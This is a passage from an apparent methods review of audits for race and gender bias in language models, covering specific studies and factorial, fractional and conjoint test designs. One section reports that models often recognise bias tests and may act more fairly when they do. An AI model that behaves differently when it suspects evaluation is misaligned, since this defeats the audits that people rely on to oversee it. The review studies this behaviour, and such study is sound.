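Their test of professional biographies shows that a disagreement rate can conceal a gender effect. They asked a model whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse, and swapped the gendered words. The swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. But the model's probabilities shifted clearly towards "nurse" for women and "professor" for men. One answer was usually so much more probable than the other that this shift did not change the model's choice. The same shift could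 matter in less clear-cut cases, where it would reduce a 50% probability of "professor" to about 38%.

This is a reason to be cautious about another null result from Yang and colleagues. They reran Tamkin and colleagues' 70 decisions on the two Llama models and found that none of 14 demographic changes affected the output significantly more than a paraphrase did. Yet on the larger model, describing the person as Black instead of White shifted the answers towards "yes" by an average of 1.0 on the log-odds scale, enough to raise a 50% chance of approval to 73%. A paraphrase may move individual answers just as far, but there is no obvious reason for it to keep favouring the same group. The test compared the size of the changes but not their direction, so it does not establish whether the model systematically favours Black applicants.

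## Whether race and gender change model outputs

Tamkin and colleagues had seen a similar shift in favour of Black applicants when they first tested Claude 2.0, Anthropic's 2023 model, on their 70 decisions. Other researchers soon reported gaps that favoured White people and men, and some audits of newer models have found almost no gap. These studies used different models, tasks, cues and outcomes, so they don't necessarily contradict one another. But these differences also make it risky to cite one study as a reason for leaving combinations out of another test.

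### Early studies with opposite results

Tamkin and colleagues compared each group with a 60-year-old White man. Claude 2.0 was more likely to say yes to women, non-binary people and all four non-White groups, and less likely to say yes to people over 60. The racial gaps were larger when the prompt stated the person's race than when a name suggested it. When only a name suggested race, the gap for Black people was not statistically significant. Tamkin and colleagues also rewrote the prompts in several styles. Emotional language widened the gaps and a formal bulleted list narrowed them, but their direction stayed the same. Stating in the prompt that discrimination is illegal removed most of the effect.

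The prompts cover every combination of race, gender and age, but the analysis estimates only main effects, not interactions. Tamkin and colleagues list this as a limitation.

Gaebler and colleagues found gaps in the same direction with real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. Eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, read each résumé and interview transcript and rated the applicant from 1 to 5. They rated women above men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above White ones. The gaps were mostly below 0.2 standard deviations. A gap of 0.2 would move an average applicant to about the 58th percentile. The pattern persisted on GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the instructions, removed the interviews, or replaced the school district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

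Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025), in *What's in a Name?*, a study first posted in 2024, found gaps that mostly ran the other way. They asked GPT-4 for a number, such as the first offer to make for someone's bicycle or a candidate's chance of winning an election. They used 14 situations with three levels of detail and 40 names, and asked each question 100 times per name, which gave 168,000 answers. These are some of the averages:

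| Question | Detail given | Black names | White names |
|---|---|---|---|
| First offer for the person's bicycle | None | $74 | $154 |
| | Make, model and year | $338 | $342 |
| | The same, plus a $500 valuation | $394 | $394 |
| First offer for the person's house | None | $351,640 | $348,488 |
| | Size, description and location | $275,710 | $302,528 |
| | The same, plus a $500,000 valuation | $449,412 | $449,675 |
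| Starting salary for a software developer | None | $75,828 | $74,488 |
| | Years of experience | $69,580 | $69,550 |

When the prompt gave no details about the bicycle, GPT-4 suggested offering Black sellers less than half as much as White sellers. Adding a valuation to the prompt removed the gap. For houses, adding a description created a gap, and in some answers GPT-4 wrote that it assumed the White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. Salinas and colleagues conclude that the advice "systematically disadvantages" names associated with racial minorities and women. This conclusion fits the purchase results better than the salary results, where the racial gaps were small and sometimes favoured Black names. The gender gap in salaries could be larger. For a lawyer with a stated number of years of experience, GPT-4 suggested $70,900 for men and $65,665 for women.

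The bicycle averages also hide an interaction between race and gender. GPT-4 suggested $226 for White men, $86 for Black men, $81 for White women and $61 for Black women. The racial gap was therefore $140 among men and $20 among women, and the $80 average is far from both. A reduced design that included only women would have missed most of the effect.

Every Black person in the study had the surname Washington and every White person had the surname Becker, so some of the racial gap could be due to the surnames rather than race. Varying the first names doesn't solve this. The gender comparisons are more reliable because men and women of the same race shared a surname.

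Both this study and Gaebler and colleagues' tested GPT-4, so the choice of model alone is unlikely to explain the opposite results. The difference in tasks may explain more. Suggesting a price or predicting an election requires a guess about the world, which stereotypes can easily influence. Rating a job applicant looks much more like the situations in which developers train models to be fair. This explanation is plausible, but neither study isolates the effect of the task.

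### Prompts that differed in more than race

Tamkin and colleagues had a language model fill in the age, race and gender in each of their 70 decisions, and the model also changed other words. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, sorted the resulting 9,450 prompts into 1,890 groups of five that should have differed only by race. They removed the race word, corrected "a" and "an", and compared the remaining text. The five texts were identical in 161 groups and still differed in the other 1,729 (91%).

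Some of the differences could easily affect a decision. A scenario about joining the military describes 30-year-old Black, Asian and Hispanic men as "young" but White and Native American men of the same age as "not young". A scenario about a film award has no typing errors in the version with a 30-year-old White man and five in the version with a 30-year-old Native American woman. Two decisions, whether to suspend a person's account and whether to block their calls, break the rule that "yes" should be good for the person.

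Tamkin and colleagues had people rate the quality of the prompts, and 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. But according to Christian and Mazor, the raters saw only 29 of the 70 decisions. Someone who reads prompts one at a time is also unlikely to notice that two versions differ.

A gap measured with these prompts therefore combines the effect of race with the effect of the other wording. If the wording varies haphazardly, much of its effect cancels out over 70 decisions, and it mainly makes the estimate noisier. The effect does not cancel out if certain wording is more common for a particular group. For instance, an unfinished "a(n)" remains in 47% of the prompts about non-binary people but only 27% of those about men. Comparisons within a single decision are especially unreliable, because one stray phrase could produce the whole gap.

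The age results are the weakest. Of the groups of prompts that should have differed only by age, 98% also differed in other wording. Many of the ages make no sense. The dataset includes a 20-year-old retired schoolteacher and 100-year-olds who want to enlist, and a model can turn down a 100-year-old recruit without being prejudiced.

The racial result has some independent support. Christian and Mazor rewrote 65 of the decisions as fixed templates, so that the versions differed only in race, gender and the necessary grammar. They tested GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on all eight combinations of four races and two genders. Knowing race and gender together made both models' answers significantly easier to predict. Both models favoured Black people, and Qwen also favoured women. These results make it less likely that bad wording produced the whole pattern in Claude 2.0, though they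 don't confirm the size of the original gaps. Their criticism also applies only to the prompts that state race and gender, not to the set that uses names.

Christian and Mazor report a much larger average change of 3.85 on the log-odds scale when comparing GPT-4.1's answers with those it gave to a version that mentioned neither race nor gender. A change that size would turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 98%. The average ignores the direction of each change, so it does not measure a gap between groups. The neutral version also replaces "he" or "she" with "they", and the study does not measure how much paraphrasing alone changes the answers.

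### Audits of newer models

Vohra and Ravikiran provide the strongest evidence that race and gender have little or no effect on the outputs of current models. They used 12 fictitious profiles each for hiring, lending and emergency triage, and tested every profile under 40 names that signalled four races and two genders. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked profiles in groups of four. The study took 40,726 requests, including some additional checks.

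Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White names, and women with men, in three domains and three answer formats. No difference was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the models rated Black names 0.047 points higher than White names on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. They shortlisted the two groups at rates that differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the data ruled out a gap much above half a percentage point in either direction. Four of the five models rated Black names higher, so a slight preference for them may well exist, but it would be under a tenth of a point on the rating scale.

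To test whether their method could find a bias, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. They estimated 0.48 for an added disparity of 0.50, and 0.19 for one of 0.25. For an added disparity of 0.10 they estimated 0.08, but chance could have produced that result. The test therefore shows that the method can detect large biases, but it could still miss biases of the size that other researchers report.

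The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their race or gender. The first candidate in a list gained 0.094 standard deviations in the rankings, whereas the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The difference between these figures is uncertain, so order may not have the larger effect. But a tester who always listed White candidates first could easily mistake an order effect for racial bias.

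Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a related mistake in a smaller side test. To save requests, they gave each application only some of the 40 names, and their assignment rule happened to put Black names on weaker applications. Those applications had averaged 2.96 in the main test, against 3.39 for the ones with White names, so one reworded instruction seemed to produce a penalty of 0.32 standard deviations for Black applicants. When they compared the same applications, the effect was 0.01. They then repeated the side test with an equal number of names from each group on every application, and the false penalty disappeared. It had come from mixing up race with application quality, not from testing fewer versions.

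Gao and colleagues found more sign of bias in their 14 hiring models, which span three years of releases. Only one model favoured White names, and it also favoured men. Models that favoured Black names also tended to favour women. Vohra and Ravikiran describe this as a reversal between older and newer models. If they are right, the gap in a new model could run in the opposite direction from the gap measured in an old one.

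The medical evidence is also mixed. Young and Matthews found no significant differences in pain management after correction, but they cite several audits that did find effects. In one, adding demographic labels to medical exam questions changed 20.3% of the answers from six models. In another, swapping the patient's gender changed 9.9% to 43.8% of emergency triage decisions, depending on the model. These rates are hard to interpret without a noise floor. In a third audit, the accuracy of 12 models varied between demographic groups by 3 to 19 percentage points.

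Another triage audit in their review compared the models' decisions with what happened to the patients. It found harmful changes in priority when the notes mentioned homelessness, psychiatric history, age or substance use, but not when they mentioned race. The null result for race is more convincing than most because the same test detected effects of other attributes.

### The cue

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers signal race. In *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of cue that a person asking for advice about health, salary or the law was Black or White, and male or female. Combining the cues and questions gave about 14.8 million prompts. They tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B, as well as GPT-5.2.

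They also asked Llama to guess the race of the person behind each prompt:

| Cue | Example for a Black user | Black users identified as Black |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | "User is a Black male" | 99.4% |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss" | 14.8% |
| First name | Tyrone | 5% to 12% |
| Earlier conversation | A question about a Cadillac Escalade | 0.1% to 1.7% |

These low rates partly reflect the instruction to choose the more plausible race for the US population when unsure, which favours "White". Even so, a biased model can look fair if it rarely infers race from the cue. Suppose a model approves people 10 percentage points less often whenever it takes them to be Black. An explicit label would reveal nearly all of this gap. With one of the lists of names, Llama took 4.9% of Black users and about 1.7% of White users to be Black. At those rates, the measured gap would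 be only 0.3 points (10 × 0.032), and a tester would need about 380,000 independent answers per group to detect it, compared with about 400 for the full 10-point gap. This calculation is simplified, because a name may affect a model's answers even when the model would not guess the person's race.

Names can be a stronger cue. Gaebler and colleagues used full names, titles and pronouns throughout a long application, and their models usually identified the intended race. Vohra and Ravikiran did not check this, and they acknowledge that weak recognition of the names could have reduced the gaps they measured.

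Tonneau and colleagues then measured how far each cue moved the answer to each question, compared with the same question without a cue. If two cues for the same group were interchangeable, the correlation between their effects should be close to 1. Different lists of names had nearly the same effects, with a correlation of 0.99. Different kinds of cues had only partly overlapping effects. The correlation was 0.84 between names and explicit labels, and it averaged only 0.49 between dialect and the other cues for Black users.

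For any single cue, the changes for Black and White users had a correlation of 0.98, but a correlation doesn't register a constant difference, so race could still matter. If a model told every Black user to ask for a salary $5,000 lower than it told every White user, the correlation would still be 1. The average outcomes are more informative. Names and earlier conversations usually produced little difference between Black and White users, while dialect and explicit labels often did. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice on the same questions, some cues led to more favourable answers for Black users and others for White users.

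Tonneau and colleagues also found that cues carry other information. Adding an earlier conversation made the prompts about five school grades harder to read, and readability itself affected the answers. An explicit label avoids most of this problem, but it is artificial and can make a model unusually careful. Salinas and colleagues chose names partly because GPT-4 often refused to answer when they stated a person's race.

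### The question and the form of the answer

Vohra and Ravikiran designed their audit to test an earlier finding by Martin Lukk, who asked models to distribute charitable aid. The models favoured minority applicants when they rated one request at a time, but put some minority groups lower when they ranked several together. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal in hiring, lending or triage, but they allowed ties and Lukk did not. A model that has to rank four identical applications without ties must base the order on something, such as the names or their position in the list. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's own materials on their five models, both effects pointed in the original direction, but neither was statistically significant. The reversal might therefore depend on the charitable-aid materials.

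Salinas and colleagues asked for prices and probabilities because numbers can reveal smaller differences than yes-or-no answers. They suggest that an earlier hiring audit may have missed racial and gender bias because it recorded only binary answers.

Many audits also leave out written text, where Sankar and colleagues found more stigma than in the answers. Vohra and Ravikiran, for example, told the models to return only integers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of clinical questions, found that the stability of a model's answers and the presence of stereotypes in its explanations were separate dimensions. Text can also affect later decisions. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 320 first names from eight combinations of race and gender, and linked unstable hiring decisions to how models describe candidates in résumé summaries.

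The amount of detail in the question also matters, as the bicycle prices show, and more detail can either reduce a bias or bring it out. When asked about chess with no information about the players, GPT-4 gave every group an average chance of winning of 50%. When the question described the player's skill, the average was 85% for men and 79% for women. Adding the players' official ratings removed the gap.

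### Recognition of the test and the age of the model

A model might behave more fairly if it recognises a bias test. To find out how often models recognise one, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests and asked what the request was for. When the request was to rank four identical applications with different names, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They did so only 2% of the time when the applications also differed in quality, and never for a single application.

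The result was very different when the models had to choose from a list of possible purposes. They called 70% of the rankings with varied applications a fairness test, but they also chose that answer for 74% of similar rankings with no demographic contrast, so the list probably suggested it. Judging by the models' own descriptions, recognition of the test is unlikely to explain why Vohra and Ravikiran found so little bias in single applications.

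It could still matter for the more obvious tests. The disparities Lukk found were several times larger when he disguised the comparison. Vohra and Ravikiran couldn't check this, because their models tied every set of identical applications. Their tests were obvious exactly when the applications were identical, so nobody can tell which caused the ties.

Newer models sometimes show smaller gaps on the same questions. When Salinas and colleagues asked about the bicycle without any details, GPT-4's suggested offers were 52% lower for Black sellers than for White sellers. With GPT-4o, released later, they were 17% lower. But the gaps have not shrunk steadily with each generation. GPT-3.5 was not generally more biased than GPT-4, and Christian and Mazor still found effects in the more recent GPT-4.1.

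Reasoning may also affect the results. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned on reasoning for two models, the rating advantage for Black names in hiring fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. They call this exploratory, and the new estimate is imprecise. Still, a test without reasoning may not describe how the same model behaves in a product that uses reasoning.

### Whether a null result carries over

The bicycle prompts show that a null result on one test doesn't automatically carry over to another. When the prompt included a valuation, GPT-4's average offers to Black and White sellers were equal to the nearest dollar, with confidence intervals only about a dollar wide. When the prompt contained no details, the same model suggested half as much for the same Black names as for White names. A researcher who had used only the first prompt could reasonably have reported that race had no effect on the offers,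 which would have been correct for that prompt but not for the second.

Extending a null result to a new setting is more reasonable when little changes. The five models Vohra and Ravikiran tested gave similar results in the hiring ratings, with an estimated standard deviation between models of 0.02 on the standardized scale. If we treat the five as a random sample of similar models, the racial gap in a sixth should lie roughly between −0.05 and 0.13 standard deviations. This range is useful for the same profiles, names and rating question, but not for a different task, because the calculation includes only the variation between models.

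A null result can also carry over because of how a system works. If a program removes every trace of race and gender before the model reads a case, neither can affect the answer. This is difficult in practice. After Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the teaching applications, models could still accurately infer the applicants' demographics from the remaining text.

Sankar and colleagues' benchmark tests one of six combinations of race and gender, and justifying that choice from these audits requires a much larger inference. None of the audits measures stigma in a model's written reasoning about mental illness. Most have the model answer with a single word or number, and many use names to signal race and gender, whereas the mental health vignettes state them. Even Vohra and Ravikiran's careful null result comes from a test that differs from the mental health test in its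 models, task, cue and outcome. Their result is a reason to expect small average gaps in some current models, but not to assume that race and gender make no difference to the reasoning.

The same caution applies to the studies that did find bias. Bias in GPT-4's bicycle prices doesn't show that a current model stigmatizes Black people with depression more than White people. To test for that, researchers have to vary race and gender in their own vignettes, with the model and outcome they intend to report.

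## Ways of testing fewer combinations and what each can estimate

Researchers who vary race and gender in their own vignettes can avoid testing every combination, but each way of doing so loses different information. They can drop some levels, change one attribute at a time, test a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations, draw a random combination for each case, or balance those draws so that every level appears equally often.

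Testing fewer combinations saves money only if the tester makes fewer model calls in total. A budget of 3,600 calls covers either 18 people with 200 calls each or six people with 600 calls each.

### Dropping levels

The simplest way to test fewer combinations is to drop some levels of an attribute and cross the rest. Dropping Hispanic people and high-school graduates from the mental health vignettes, for example, reduces the 18 combinations of race, gender and education to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The tester can estimate every main effect and interaction among those eight, but learns nothing directly about the dropped groups. It may be reasonable to assume that results for high-school graduates fall between those for the other two education levels. Races have no such order, so results for Black and White people give no estimate for Hispanic people.

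Many bias tests drop levels by including only men and women. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026), for example, varied a single binary sex marker, which it acknowledges as a limitation. Huang, Shamim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that leaving out other genders can make a biased model look fair. They gave six models 1,388 vehicle insurance claims, each with a photograph of the accident and details such as the vehicle's cost. The claimant's gender field read "Male", "Female", "Non-binary" or "Not Specified". They crossed these four values with the presence or absence of a first name and of a short accident description, which made 16 prompts per claim and 133,248 evaluations across the six models. The models judged whether each claim was eligible, how severe the damage was and how much to pay.

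Nine differences between gender values were significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and eight involved "Non-binary" or "Not Specified". The ninth came from GPT-4o, whose average payout was $128 higher for men than for women when the prompt included a name but no description. When the prompt included both, no model treated men and women significantly differently. Huang and colleagues conclude that a conventional audit would have passed all six models, although three showed a disparity somewhere in the full design.

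That comparison combines two omissions, because the conventional audit leaves out prompt versions as well as gender values. Their results make it possible to separate the two. This table counts the models with at least one significant difference:

| Gender values tested | Prompt with name and description | All four prompt versions |
|---|---|---|
| "Male" and "Female" | None | 1 (GPT-4o) |
| All four | 1 (GPT-4o) | 3 (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

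With the fullest prompt, leaving out the two extra gender values would therefore have hidden disparities in one model. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a difference only when the tester added both gender values and prompt versions. (A smaller audit would correct for fewer comparisons, so it might find slightly more than these counts suggest.)

Huang and colleagues also write that bias is "concentrated almost entirely" among non-binary claimants and those with no specified gender. The count is less striking because four gender values make six pairs, and only one of those pairs is male and female. If the nine differences had fallen on pairs at random, seven or eight on average would have involved at least one of the other two values. "Non-binary" appears in four of the nine differences, as often as "Male". Only "Not Specified" stands out, with seven, and it describes a missing answer rather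 than a gender.

Some of the differences may also come from the names in the prompts. Whenever a prompt included a name, men were James, women were Mary, non-binary people were Alex and people with no specified gender were Taylor. GPT-4o's higher payouts for "Not Specified" were significant only when the prompt included a name, so the model may have been responding to "Taylor", a possibility that Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Two of the nine differences can't come from names because the prompts had none. In those, GPT-4o paid non-binary claimants $236 more than men, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 91.2% of claims from non-binary people, compared with 89.4% when the gender was not specified. The study is a good reason to test every value that a real form allows, but it is weaker evidence that most gender bias lies outside comparisons of men and women.

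### Changing one attribute at a time

A tester can also choose a reference person, such as a White man with a college education, and change one attribute at a time. For the 18 combinations above, this takes six people, the reference person plus two who differ only in race, one only in gender and two only in education. For the 135 combinations of age, gender and race that Tamkin and colleagues used, it would take 15.

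Varying one attribute at a time saves more prompts as the number of attributes grows. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked models to assign children in an emergency department to one of five urgency levels. They compared each case with no added information to versions that each added one phrase, such as the child's race or insurance status. They tested 39 values of 18 attributes, so each case needed 40 prompts. Testing every combination of those values would have needed 655,360 prompts per case.

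This design estimates how each change affects the reference person. The estimates apply to everyone if the effects of the attributes add, but otherwise they depend on which reference person the tester chose. In the loan example with an interaction, a tester who starts with White men finds a gender gap of 5 points and a race gap of 10, while one who starts with Black women finds a gender gap of 15 and a race gap of 20. Each tests only three of the four groups, so neither can detect that the effects don't add.

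The same problem can arise with the cues for a single attribute. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a gender audit of emergency triage, examined whether Gemini 3 Flash was responding to the patient's stated gender or to the name. The direction of the model's bias depended on the combination of the two, so a test that changed only one of them would have missed this dependence.

Comparing a labelled case with an unlabelled one can mislead, because any added phrase may change the answer. In Aljohani and colleagues' audit, the small model Qwen2.5-7B changed its urgency level in 19.0% of cases when the added phrase described the child as Black and in 15.9% when it described the child as White. To measure a racial gap, a tester should compare the two labelled versions with each other.

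Comparing labels can also reveal an effect that the rates of change conceal. Stating that the family spoke English changed 19.0% of Qwen's answers, and stating that they needed an interpreter changed 25.9%. Those figures look fairly similar, but the changes mostly went in opposite directions:

| Added phrase | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|
| English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% |

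With the same number of answers, changing one attribute at a time can also give a less precise estimate of each gap than a full crossing. Suppose a tester has three attributes with two levels each and a budget of 1,200 yes-or-no answers. One-at-a-time testing collects 300 answers about each of four people and uses only two of those people to estimate the gender gap. A full crossing collects 150 answers about each of eight people, four men and four women, so all 1,200 answers help estimate the average gender gap. For approval rates near 50%, the standard error falls from 4.1 percentage points to 2.9. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* makes the same argument about clinical trials, where crossed designs often need substantially fewer participants than separate experiments.

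### Testing a chosen fraction

A fractional factorial design is a set of combinations that the tester chooses by rule, so that each attribute still varies evenly. The British statistician David Finney introduced these designs in 1945 for agricultural experiments. Their main danger is aliasing, where the tester can't separate two effects. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives an example from chemistry. Every run at 250 degrees uses 1.0% catalyst and every run at 200 degrees uses 1.5%, so nobody can tell whether the temperature or the catalyst changed the yield. In the insurance prompts that include names, the effects of the name "Taylor" and the value "Not Specified" can't be separated either.

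Aliasing is harder to notice when it involves an interaction. Suppose a tester varies three attributes and codes each level as +1 or −1:

- A is race: +1 for White, −1 for Black.
- B is gender: +1 for men, −1 for women.
- C is education: +1 for college, −1 for no college.

There are eight combinations. The tester keeps the four in which C = AB, so education equals the product of the codes for race and gender. Suppose also that the model's true approval rate is 65 + 5AB, which does not depend on education at all:

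| Person tested | A | B | C = AB | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man, college | +1 | +1 | +1 | 70% |
| White woman, no college | +1 | −1 | −1 | 60% |
| Black man, no college | −1 | +1 | −1 | 60% |
| Black woman, college | −1 | −1 | +1 | 70% |

Education has no effect on the model's decisions, but it appears to make a 10-point difference in this set, where the model approves 70% of people with a college education and 60% of those without. This happens even though the set looks balanced, with two people at each level of each attribute and all four combinations of any two attributes.

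To see why, write the approval rate in its most general form. Eight numbers are enough to describe any pattern across the eight combinations:

rate = m + aA + bB + cC + dAB + eAC + fBC + gABC

The number m is the overall average. The numbers a, b and c describe the main effects, each as half of the gap between the two levels. The remaining four describe interactions. In the fraction, C = AB, and the square of any code is 1. It follows that AC = B, BC = A and ABC = 1, and the formula shrinks to:

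rate = (m + g) + (a + f)A + (b + e)B + (c + d)C

The test can estimate these four sums but not their individual terms. In the example, c + d is 5, which could mean an education effect (c = 5, d = 0) or an interaction between race and gender (c = 0, d = 5). Repeating the four prompts would measure the sum more precisely but would not separate c from d. Aliasing can also hide an effect. If c is 5 and d is −5, the sum is zero and the test misses a 10-point effect of education.

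The tester can separate the two by adding the other four people, for whom C = −AB, but this completes the full crossing. Among these four, the model approves 60% of those with a college education and 70% of those without. The apparent effect of education is +10 points in one half and −10 in the other, so it averages to zero, and the change of sign shows that the difference came from the interaction.

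Real results show how large this error could be. When Salinas and colleagues collected bicycle offers without giving any details, the offers were $226 for White men, $86 for Black men, $81 for White women and $61 for Black women. Suppose someone had added education using the rule C = AB, and education had made no difference. Offers would have averaged $143.50 for people with a college education and $83.50 for people without one. The false education effect would have been $60, compared with a race gap of $80.

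#### Resolution and the interactions a tester assumes away

Statisticians grade fractional designs by their resolution, which measures how well they separate main effects from interactions. For a fraction with one rule, it is easy to calculate. Multiplying both sides of C = AB by C gives ABC = 1, and the three letters mean that the resolution is 3. With five attributes and the rule E = ABCD, the corresponding product is ABCDE = 1, so the resolution is 5. If a design uses several rules, its resolution is the length of the shortest product that always equals 1. These are the smallest standard examples with two-level attributes:

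| Resolution | Example | A main effect is inseparable from | A two-way interaction is inseparable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 of 8 combinations | a two-way interaction | a main effect |
| 4 | 8 of 16 combinations | a three-way interaction | another two-way interaction |
| 5 | 16 of 32 combinations | a four-way interaction | a three-way interaction |

SAS's *The FACTEX Procedure*, a software manual, warns that resolution 3 designs "offer no protection against interactions" and recommends resolution 5 when resources allow. *Multiphase optimization of a multicomponent intervention for informal dementia caregivers*, a trial protocol, uses a resolution 5 design with 16 of the 32 combinations of five kinds of support, chosen to estimate the main effects and two-way interactions.

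These simple rules work best when every attribute has two levels. With three races and two genders, no set smaller than all six combinations can include each race and each gender equally often, unless some combinations appear more than once. For larger designs with mixed numbers of levels, a computer can search for a good set. *Emotional expression in music* varied seven musical features with two to six levels each, which made 14,400 combinations. It used an algorithm to choose a subset in which the levels, and the pairs of levels, appeared about equally often. The researcher still has to decide in advance which effects the set should separate.

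A resolution 5 design relies on the assumption that high-order interactions, which involve three or more attributes, are rare or small. In a three-way interaction, for example, the interaction between race and gender differs between people with and without a college education. Experience in agriculture and industry suggests that main effects and two-way interactions usually matter more than high-order ones. This may not hold for language models, so it needs to be tested.

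A model that makes yes-or-no decisions may have a threshold, so that one or two characteristics don't change its answer but three together do. Suppose such a model approves everyone except Black women without a college education. The average approval rate across the eight combinations is 87.5%, and in the formula above every main effect and every interaction, including the three-way one, has the same absolute size, 12.5 percentage points. The fraction with C = AB does not include a Black woman without a college education. The model would approve all four people in that fraction, so the test would find no bias.

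A resolution 3 design requires the much stronger assumption that two-way interactions are also negligible. That assumption may be acceptable for a quick search among many attributes, with a larger test to follow. It makes no sense in a study of whether a model treats Black women differently from what we would expect from the separate effects of race and gender, because that difference is a two-way interaction.

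### Drawing a random person for each case

Survey researchers often face far more combinations than they could test, so they usually draw combinations at random. In a conjoint experiment, each respondent compares fictitious profiles whose attributes a computer has drawn at random. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) reanalysed an experiment by Ono and Burden on the effect of a political candidate's gender. The profiles had 13 attributes, including age, party and position on abortion, which made 9,953,280 possible candidates. The 1,583 respondents judged ten pairs each, or 31,660 profiles in total. They saw at most 0.3% of the possible candidates, but their choices were still enough to estimate that being a woman reduced a candidate's chance of being chosen by 1.25 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 2.36.

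This works because the computer draws gender independently of everything else. The female candidates have, on average, the same mix of ages, parties and opinions as the male candidates, so the difference between the two groups' results estimates the effect of gender. Precision depends on how many profiles in total have women and how many have men, and most exact combinations don't need to appear.

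The same method works with language models. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) used conjoint experiments to examine whether models can stand in for human respondents. In a bias test, the tester would draw a new race, gender and education level for each case, then compare the average answer for all the men with the average for all the women. A study that needs an overall level, such as average stigma, rather than a gap between groups can average the answers across all the cases.

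The method requires a new random draw of combinations for each case. If a tester draws four combinations once and uses them for every case, the result is a fractional design in which chance determines which effects are aliased.

#### Why the average depends on who is in it

The usual target of a conjoint experiment is the average marginal component effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability of choosing a profile when one attribute changes, with the others held fixed and then averaged over their joint distribution. With only race and gender, and two races, the average effect of gender is:

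(share of White people × gender gap among White people) + (share of Black people × gender gap among Black people)

In the loan example with an interaction, the gender gap is 5 points among White people and 15 among Black people. The average gap is 10 points if the tester draws both races equally often, 7 if 80% of the people are White, and 13 if 80% are Black. Two testers could report different gender gaps for the same model without either making a mistake. If both gaps were 5 points, the average would be 5 for any racial mix.

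De la Cuesta and colleagues found that how often each level is drawn changed the conclusion about candidates for Congress. With every level equally likely, the estimated effect of being a woman was only −0.09 percentage points. But drawing levels equally often creates many candidates with combinations that are unusual among real politicians. When the researchers weighted the profiles to resemble actual members of Congress, women had a disadvantage as Republicans and an advantage as Democrats. In their review of political science articles from 2014 to 2018, 88% of conjoint studies had used equal probabilities.

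A tester can often correct the weights afterwards if the sample includes enough people from each relevant group. With 100 Black and 100 White people, for example, the tester can estimate the gender gap within each race and combine the two gaps in any proportion. Reweighting can't recover the gap among Black people if the test includes only White people.

A test that draws combinations at random can also estimate an interaction directly, by comparing the gender gap among Black people with the gender gap among White people. *Prominence Perceptions as a Heuristic in Contexts of Low Information* (2023) describes an interaction as the difference between two average effects, and compares the effect of a candidate's income at high and low levels of public prominence.

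#### What a single draw per case loses

The main disadvantage of drawing one person per case is that the tester never sees the same case with a man and a woman. Differences between cases then add noise to the gender gap. Suppose a model gives scores from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20 points between cases and 5 points between repeated runs of the same prompt. The gender gap is the same in every case. A tester has 200 cases and can either test a man and a woman in each one, or draw one person per case and get 100 of each:

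| Design | Answers | Standard error of the gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Man and woman in each case | 400 | 0.5 points |
| One person per case | 200 | 2.9 points |

Testing each case with one person instead of a pair halves the number of answers, but it makes the standard error almost six times as large. To match the paired test's standard error, the tester would need 6,800 cases.

When gender is the attribute of interest, a good compromise is to draw a race and an education level for each case, then test both a man and a woman with those characteristics. This takes two prompts per case instead of 18, compares the man and the woman within the same case, and still averages over race and education. It does not estimate the racial gap in any individual case.

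### Balancing the random draws

Independent draws can be uneven. If a tester has 24 cases and draws a man or a woman for each with equal probability, the chance of getting exactly 12 of each is only 16%, and the chance of a 16-to-8 split or worse is 15%. Smaller groups are more prone to imbalance. Three independent draws from three races leave out at least one race 78% of the time.

To avoid this, the tester can write a list in which every level appears equally often, shuffle it and assign one entry to each case. For 24 cases and six combinations of race and gender, the list would contain each combination four times. The test then has 12 men and 12 women, and eight people of each race, but chance still decides which person goes with which case. Shuffling also protects against an assignment rule that happens to follow the quality of the cases. Such a rule briefly led Vohra and Ravikiran to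 find a false penalty for Black names.

Balancing the genders improves the overall average more than the precision of the gender gap. A split of 16 men to 8 women, instead of 12 to 12, raises the standard error of the gap by only about 6%. But if the model scores men 10 points higher than women, the same split raises the overall average by 1.7 points. Imbalance is less of a problem in large tests, since 2,000 independent draws will usually come within a percentage point or two of an even split.

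Having equal numbers of each race and each gender is not enough, however. A set of 12 White men and 12 Black women meets that condition, but race and gender always change together. The tester should balance the combinations of race and gender where possible, or at least check that each one occurs.

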